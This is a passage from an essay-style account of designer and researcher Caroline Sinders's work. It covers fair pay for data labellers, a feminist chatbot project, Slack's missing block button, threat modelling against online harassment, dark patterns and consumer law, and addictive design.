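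| $21.30 (Seattle minimum, 2026) | $170.40 | $26.22 | 14.6 cents |
| $22.14 (Seattle minimum, 2027) | $177.12 | $27.25 | 15.1 cents |

A client who still paid 11 cents would therefore be paying well below Seattle's minimum wage, which may be lower than a living wage.

When the calculator launched, Sinders had set its wage at $11 an hour, which Motherboard reported as Washington State's minimum wage. A 20-second task that pays 8 cents works out to $14.40 an hour, which is above that rate but far below the $19 in the podcast.

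Sinders acknowledged that the calculation leaves out taxes, which in many countries are higher for freelancers. It also leaves out unpaid time spent looking for tasks. If searching took up one of the six and a half hours, the price would have to rise from 11 cents to about 13. The estimate of 20 seconds per task matters even more, since a 30-second task should cost over 16 cents. And a Seattle wage doesn't reflect the cost of living in India, where the second-largest group of Mechanical Turk workers lives.

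The Nation treats the calculator as a "mathematical provocation" more than a working tool. Sinders told the magazine that workers could use it in campaigns, but that it was mainly for the small start-ups, laboratories and artists who hire them. It may well persuade clients to pay more if they have misjudged how long a task takes, but it can't compel those who underpay on purpose. The Nation reports that workers on Mechanical Turk earn an estimated average of $2 an hour.

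A large platform could do more. Appen, which bought CrowdFlower in 2019, told The Nation that it uses AI to predict how long tasks will take and tries to meet local minimum wages in more than 130 countries. People are still discussing what the minimum should be. WageIndicator Foundation's *AI Runs on Human Labour* (2026) describes a session with the Data Labelers Association on setting base pay by the cost of living, which would avoid applying Seattle's wages to everyone.

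### The planned chatbot

Sinders wanted to use the collected texts to train a feminist chatbot, and was less interested in making it sound human than in reimagining how machines speak. The project is still far from producing that chatbot. In October 2021, Cong and Zheng, two students at the University of Amsterdam, wrote in *Building a Feminist Dataset* that it had dealt only with collecting and labelling data. In the Goethe-Institut essay, Sinders also lists two steps so far, collection and cleaning.

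Cong and Zheng tested the method by following Sinders's guidelines to build a data set about childcare. They searched for terms such as "unpaid work" and "migrant labor" instead of "mother", looked past the first pages of Google's results and took conversations only from fully public forums. They praised Sinders for treating data collection as a form of resistance. But the work was demanding, and they saw a mismatch between its slow pace and the huge amount of text a model needs. They suggested recruiting a network of volunteers, as the group Art + Feminism does for Wikipedia.

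Volunteers would help, but not enough to train a modern language model from scratch. The practical alternative is to adjust an existing model with a small, carefully chosen collection of texts, which can noticeably change how it writes. But the chatbot would then depend on text that a company had scraped in bulk and on labelling done under conditions Sinders could not inspect, so only the adjustment would meet the project's own standard. A crude chatbot trained only on the workshop texts would be more consistent with that standard, though much less useful.

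Sinders seems content for the text model to be crude, telling Silicon Republic that it will be "misshapen" because it mixes poetry, blog posts and song lyrics. Annotating the texts by hand is an artistic choice, and Sinders conceded that nobody would normally build a language model that way. A laboratory would have finished sooner with fewer participants, but an art project can repeat steps and follow up a participant's odd suggestion.

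Sinders's broader reply is that failure is part of the project's purpose. Sinders told Zuckerman that the project would never be truly intersectional, and questioned whether any software could be feminist. "I'm the experiment," Sinders said, meaning that Sinders had to make each compromise openly and justify it, eventually in a book. One compromise is working on a MacBook Pro, which Sinders does not consider a feminist tool but values for its accessibility features.

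This is a reasonable defence of an art project, although it would excuse almost any result if Sinders did not also say what went wrong. Her admission about white women is usefully specific. Careful planning, community venues and the lack of a citation requirement did not prevent the imbalance. Counting the texts and their authors before and after the stricter rule would show whether it worked.

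## Platform responsibility and doubts about feminist technology, from 2021

### Slack and the missing block button

In 2021 the workplace chat service Slack introduced a feature that let almost any user message any other. Slack had no block button. Sinders, who had just studied safety features on such platforms during the Harvard residency, criticised the new feature in the online magazine *Slate* with a colleague, Vandinika Shukla. Sinders told Zuckerman on Reimagining the Internet that people could opt out but would still see the message in their email.

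Sinders had been asking for a block button for some time. According to the Mozilla Foundation petition *Tell Slack*, she documented the sexual harassment of a friend on Slack in 2019 and started a campaign with two advocacy groups, Coworker.org and UltraViolet. Slack replied that it made a tool for work and that blocking would reduce professional communication in an office. Sinders could see why a company with more than 10,000 employees might want them all to be able to reach each other. But alumni, groups of friends, activists and conference organisers used Slack too. Zuckerman thought the defence failed even for offices, since sexual harassment happens there as well. An employer can discipline its own staff, but it has little power over the outsiders whom the new feature let in.

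Sinders's remedy was threat modelling, which means listing who might misuse a system, how, how likely that is and what would reduce the harm. This is easy to do for Slack's invitations. A former partner who knew someone's email address could write abuse into an invitation. Slack sent invitations from a generic address, so a recipient who filtered it out would also have missed those from genuine contacts. Sinders already had the friend's case as evidence that the risk was real. Slack could have withheld the text until the recipient accepted the invitation, and let people block a sender. It hastily revised the feature after public criticism, so it could probably have revised it before the launch.

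Sinders attributed the oversight to a design culture in which designers imagine only the ideal use of a product. Silicon Valley's teams are also largely white and North American, and may include few people who have experienced online harassment. Sinders mostly meets people whom a product has already harmed, and so starts from the question "What could possibly go wrong?" The title of an interview in the German design magazine PAGE, *To me, the users are not abstract but real people*, makes the same point. In 2024 Sinders told Hopkinson that a designer who joins a safety team typically interviews 10 or 15 people, makes the basic mistakes for a few years and then moves to another team. Sinders would prefer companies to hire designers who have already spent years researching a subject such as misinformation or gender-based violence.

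In 2023 Sinders took a similar approach to encrypted messaging. Encryption protects a message in transit but doesn't stop the recipient from passing it on, so the workshop at MozFest looked at apps that nudge people to forward messages to insecure channels, and at insecure apps whose interfaces make them look safe. In *Which Messaging App is Truly Secure?* (2023), an October episode of the podcast *It Could Happen Here*, Sinders discussed that question with security researcher Cooper Quintin.

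Threat modelling can also show that a precaution is useless. Some of the people Sinders trains put their phones in the refrigerator so that nobody can listen in. Sinders told Hopkinson that if someone is listening through a phone, they have probably put malicious software on it, which will still be there when the phone comes out. The lab tells people to have the phone checked, but lets them keep using the refrigerator, since it does no harm.

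### Seatbelts and airbags

Sinders wanted some protections to become standard everywhere, and told Zuckerman that people should look for "the seatbelt of online safety". The seatbelt was an open design that every carmaker could adopt. By 2024 Sinders was more specific, and described blocking as the seatbelt of the internet.

Zuckerman pointed out that the industry had also used the seatbelt to resist the airbag, which was far more expensive. His point is more true of American seatbelt laws than of the belt itself. In 1984 the federal government offered to drop its demand for automatic protection, such as airbags, if enough states required people to wear seatbelts, and carmakers then lobbied for those laws.

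Sinders told Hopkinson that platforms need more trust and safety staff and more content moderators, with good pay, training and support. Companies may take years to make these expensive hires, or never make them, so Sinders also asks for better settings in the meantime. Policy specialists sometimes object that settings leave the work to the victim. Sinders agrees, but some of the lab's clients have had to flee their homes and can't wait for a company to reorganise.

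Sinders would want the settings even on a well-staffed platform, because people deserve control over what reaches them. One such setting would be a button that clears all of a user's mentions. People often advise targets of abuse to go offline for a while, but on Twitter a thousand hostile messages would be waiting when they came back, with no way to delete them all at once.

So it would be a mistake to hold back the cheap measure in the hope of forcing companies to pay for the expensive one. But Zuckerman's warning still applies to what happens after a company gives in. In 2023, Sinders joined Mozilla and the digital rights group Fight for the Future in a new campaign against Slack. On 5 July, a few months into the campaign, Slack announced that members would be able to hide another member's messages. Sinders called this a big win, but noted that it was not a block button. The timing suggests,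 but doesn't prove, that the campaign helped. Even so, Sinders had been pressing Slack since 2018 or 2019 for something most other platforms already had.

### Small social networks

Zuckerman also asked how Sinders would build a social network on feminist values. Sinders began with size, and suggested designing a paper zine (a small homemade magazine) rather than an encyclopedia. Sinders said a network did not have to last forever or become the next Facebook. It could grow with its community up to a limit, and people who did not fit could start another.

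Sinders tells students that anyone who builds a space is responsible for the people in it, even if there are only five or ten. The builder needs a code of conduct, a way to report problems, a system for reviewing reports and a "ladder of consequences", by which Sinders means a policy, decided in advance, on how to respond to different kinds of behavior and how to tell the person involved. The policy has to allow for ordinary friction, because "community doesn't mean friendship" and people will argue about trivial things, but it also has to cover arguments that turn into abuse.

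Sinders returned to the idea in 2023, telling The Good Robot that feminist trust and safety might be possible in a network of 100 people, which could perhaps be a blueprint for larger ones. But Sinders said a safe network might have to be partly closed, and asked whether that is "truly feminist" if people who face less harm can be more public. Journalists and activists already censor themselves or leave platforms because of harassment. A closed network may protect them, but reporters who leave the public one also lose readers and sources.

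Dividing a platform of 3 billion people into groups of 100 would also create 30 million networks, each with somebody handling reports, and most of these people would presumably be unpaid. Small networks would not stop attacks planned elsewhere. Sinders recalled that when Gamergate's supporters planned harassment on Reddit and carried it out on Twitter, Twitter would not accept the Reddit threads as evidence. With millions of separate networks, moderators would see even less of a campaign. Small networks therefore seem better as an addition to large platforms than as a replacement.

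In *Potato Internet*, an art project for a 2023–2024 residency at CultureHub in Los Angeles, Sinders also explores what would happen if technology scaled down during the climate crisis. The project uses potatoes and mesh networks made from recycled waste (in a mesh network, devices pass data directly to one another).

### Why Sinders doubts that technology can be feminist

The Good Robot asks all its guests what good technology is and whether it is possible. Sinders distrusted the word "good", because what is fair to one group may not be equitable for another. Sinders said that technology sometimes mirrors society's bias and also amplifies it. Much technology comes from Silicon Valley and from companies that depend on venture capital investors, who expect rapid growth. Sinders doubted that anyone could make feminist technology under capitalism and this corporate structure, but still thought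 something better than the present was always possible. Sinders wanted regulation and social change to bring it about, even if the final goal was more than a generation away.

Slack fits the argument about growth quite well. Zuckerman observed in 2021 that a designer who tries to harm as few people as possible will work differently from one who needs a billion users quickly, and that the economic system favours the latter. But venture capital can't be the whole explanation, because Wikipedia has no such investors and Sinders doesn't consider its handling of harassment feminist either, for reasons related to unpaid labour. She also said at one point that we may never have feminist technology, and at another that we can't have it under present structures. Only the second claim leaves a reason to change those structures to make feminist technology possible.

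McInerney asked why someone with these doubts had founded *Feminist Data Set*. Sinders answered mostly by explaining that the project began before the doubts did. The project had become "maybe not as hopeful", but Sinders was still invested in asking what feminist AI is and whether it is possible. This position is consistent, because someone can test an idea without assuming it will work.

McInerney suggested two ways of thinking about the problem. One was utopia as a method, which her co-host, Eleanor Drage, has written about and which people practise without expecting to complete it. The other was "non-reformist reforms", for which she cited *Against Borders*, by Gracie Mae Bradley and Luke de Noronha. These reforms reduce the harm a system does without making the system more secure, which is a stricter test than Sinders's "better". A block button passes fairly easily, because it helps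 the person being harassed whoever owns the platform. A more accurate system for profiling users might treat them more equally and still fail, because it would give the company more power over all of them.

Sinders's own, more modest ideal was that people should be able to criticise a tool without criticising those who need it, and that its makers should expect to keep repairing it. Sinders called this care, and said it requires constant maintenance.

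### Good rules, badly applied

When the hosts asked about feminist trust and safety, Sinders said Facebook's written policy was "actually quite good" but fell short of being feminist because Meta applied it inconsistently and did not explain how it made decisions. A year later, Sinders told Hopkinson that the rules on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and, until Elon Musk bought it, Twitter had all been fairly good, but that the companies had not enforced them at scale.

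These judgements predate January 2025, when Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct and began letting users call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation. It also stopped searching automatically for less severe violations and began waiting for someone to report them. The argument was mainly that Meta should follow its own rules, and it is now somewhat weaker because those rules protect fewer people. Relying on reports also puts more of the work on victims, as Sinders's critics had said of privacy settings.

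Sinders also criticised Wikimedia, a former employer. Its volunteers do much of their work in the open, which addresses part of the complaint about Meta, but Sinders said on The Good Robot that relying so heavily on volunteer labour is not a feminist principle. The objection is strongest where volunteers have to read threats and investigate abuse, since Sinders wants paid moderators who do the same work to receive training and care.

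Accountability also means repairing harm. Sinders thinks investigations should take some time, and victims need care and guidance that reporting systems don't provide. Someone whose address is circulating on Twitter also has to protect accounts and records elsewhere. Sinders's lab helps with this for free, but Sinders thinks the platform arguably should. For conflicts within a community, Sinders sees a role for mediators and restorative justice, in which the person who caused the harm has to face it and help repair it. Sinders did not work out how a company with billions of users would offer any of this.

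Platforms also cannot simply refer people to the police. Seattle's police let residents register an address in advance if they fear swatting. Sinders told Hopkinson that other cities don't, and that sending a client to the New Orleans police could make matters worse. The lab supports abolishing the police, but it explains to clients that a police report can help with a later court case and lets them decide whether to file one.

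When a company tells Sinders that a change is impossible, the lab tries to find out whether engineers can't make it or an executive has refused it. An executive's refusal is easier to challenge, but much depends on who the executive is. With Madeleine Mays of CBS News, the lab studied Musk's posts before the 2024 American election. Sinders told Siegel Family Endowment that a significant portion of the posts shared misinformation, and that users found it very hard to see less of Musk without blocking him. Blocking the platform's owner doesn't affect what he promotes to other users.

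### Harassment literacy

Sinders uses the term "harassment literacy" for a general public understanding of the forms harassment takes and how to respond. Sinders told The Good Robot that even young people who are good with technology are unprepared for harassment until it happens to them. Social networks turn many settings on automatically, and sensible precautions, such as using another name or hiding where one lives, go against what everybody else on the network does. Even Sinders, an expert, finds the risks of being so exposed hard to judge.

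Sinders said that people already do threat modelling when they decide whether to cross a busy street, but nobody teaches them to apply it online. People need to do some reading to learn that doxxing may expose a visa number or a parent's telephone number as well as a home address. Sinders also said that open-source groups need someone trained to apply their code of conduct and to recognise cases less extreme than physical violence, though groups sometimes think that having a code is enough.

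The most useful part of the idea concerns bystanders. "Harassment's straightforward," Sinders said, but people's feelings about the harasser are complicated. When a friend harasses a stranger, people are tempted to look for something the stranger did to provoke it, but sometimes there was nothing and the friend just didn't like that person. This temptation is a particular danger in the small networks Sinders recommends, where whoever reviews a report will often know the accused. Sinders hopes younger people, who seem to have a subtler sense of harm and justice, will learn this sooner, but offered no evidence beyond personal impressions.

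Sinders also thought that if the public understood this, they would more easily see why software isn't neutral. That is plausible, although someone can recognise a dogpile without knowing how a company trained a model.

For research, Sinders had entered some of Gamergate's online spaces without telling the members, and another researcher objected that Sinders should have told them. "I'm absolutely not going to announce that I'm here," Sinders told the podcast, explaining that doing so would have invited harassment. Gamergate's supporters later targeted Sinders's family and repeatedly contacted Sinders's employer.

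The objection rests on informed consent, the principle that people should know when someone is studying them and be able to refuse. It is weak for a public forum, which anyone may read and where an announcement might have changed how people behaved, but stronger for private channels. Gamergate had both, and Sinders did not say which were involved. Danger to the researcher is a good reason for secrecy, but it doesn't determine how much of a private conversation the researcher may record or publish. Sinders said she had many thoughts about whether these were the best methods, and Drage said her own students had trouble getting ethical approval for similar work.

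### Consumer law and collective action

By 2024 Sinders often described online safety as consumer safety, which puts it under existing laws. Sinders told Hopkinson that when people say users should be more careful about misleading websites, the answer is that the practice is "also just illegal".

Sinders's main example was dark patterns, which Sinders prefers to call harmful design patterns: designs that confuse or push people into choices they would not otherwise make. A familiar one is a subscription that continues after the customer thinks they have cancelled it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission treats a subscription as a contract whose terms the company must not misrepresent. Privacy law in Britain and the European Union also covers designs that trick people into giving up data. Sinders was encouraged that California's privacy act and Europe's Digital Services Act mention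 dark patterns by name, and hoped that Congress might yet pass the DETOUR Act, a bill against them. (Sinders credited the bill to Senator Ron Wyden, but its lead sponsors were Mark Warner and Deb Fischer.)

Laws banning manipulative design have not stopped it. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom investigated Facebook, Snapchat, TikTok, Shein, Zalando and Booking.com in May 2025. According to EDRi's *New research shows online platforms use manipulative design to influence users* (2025), all of them still steered people towards choices that benefited the platform. Regulators evidently have the same trouble with enforcement that Sinders found inside the companies. Sinders wanted every member of Congress to employ a technologist, which would help more with writing laws than with applying them.

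Small organisations also need to work together. Sinders belongs to a network of former technology fellows, many of them independent or in small labs, who share contacts and advice on problems such as state threats and lack of money. Sinders told Hopkinson that funders now see online harassment as an old topic, though it is still a problem. The network has found it hard to define "public interest technology". Sinders told Siegel Family Endowment that such technology should put public needs first, like a pregnancy app that protects a particular community's privacy, but worried that OpenAI could claim to fit a loose definition. Sometimes no new technology is necessary, which Sinders teaches as the "power of a PDF". After Hurricane Ida hit Louisiana in 2021, people most needed someone to help them fill in forms for federal aid.

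### Generative AI and addictive design

Sinders distinguishes generative AI, in which people type prompts into a finished system, from art whose makers collect the data and build the model themselves. *Feminist Data Set* is the second kind. Sinders works with generative AI as part of the Algorithmic Resistance Research Group, a loose collective founded by the artist Eryk Salvaggio. Its members push AI systems into errors and turn the results into art. Salvaggio's website, Cybernetic Forests, lists Sinders among those who took part in DEF CON 31, a large hacker convention, in 2023. Sinders and Salvaggio also discussed this work, labour activism and feminist technology in *Eryk Salvaggio & Caroline Sinders*, an episode of the podcast Urgent Futures. Pushing a finished system into errors can expose some of its makers' assumptions, but it gives the artist no say over the data or labour that went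 into it.

*Dark Patterns and Photography w/ Caroline Sinders*, an Integrity Institute podcast episode for people who work on platform safety, covers how photography is analogous to generative AI. On The Good Robot, Sinders had earlier recalled a teacher's essay arguing that phone cameras had made everyone a photographer. The comparison is helpful on who gets to make pictures but less helpful on copyright, because a camera does not learn from other photographers' work. Sinders took up copyright separately, and in late 2024 was planning a meeting with DACS, a British artists' rights organisation, a report for a government inquiry into generative AI, and a zine with the Canadian group UKAI to explain AI to artists.

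Sinders's newest subject is addiction. In 2024 Sinders, whose parent was an alcoholic, told Hopkinson that addiction means more than finding it hard to put down a phone, and that discussing it requires clinical definitions and thresholds, and experts who will not start a moral panic. Sinders then worked with Romy Gad el Rab, a psychiatrist who treats online addiction. They discussed its causes on the panel *Designed to Hook* at CPDP, a data protection conference. In March 2026, *Exploratory study of Addicting Design* (Sinders and Gad el Rab, 2026), commissioned by Bits of Freedom, examined the part that design plays.

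Slack could add a block button without giving up its business, because harassment was a side effect of making people easy to reach. But a company that earns money from the time people spend on its platform has much more to lose by making it easier to leave.
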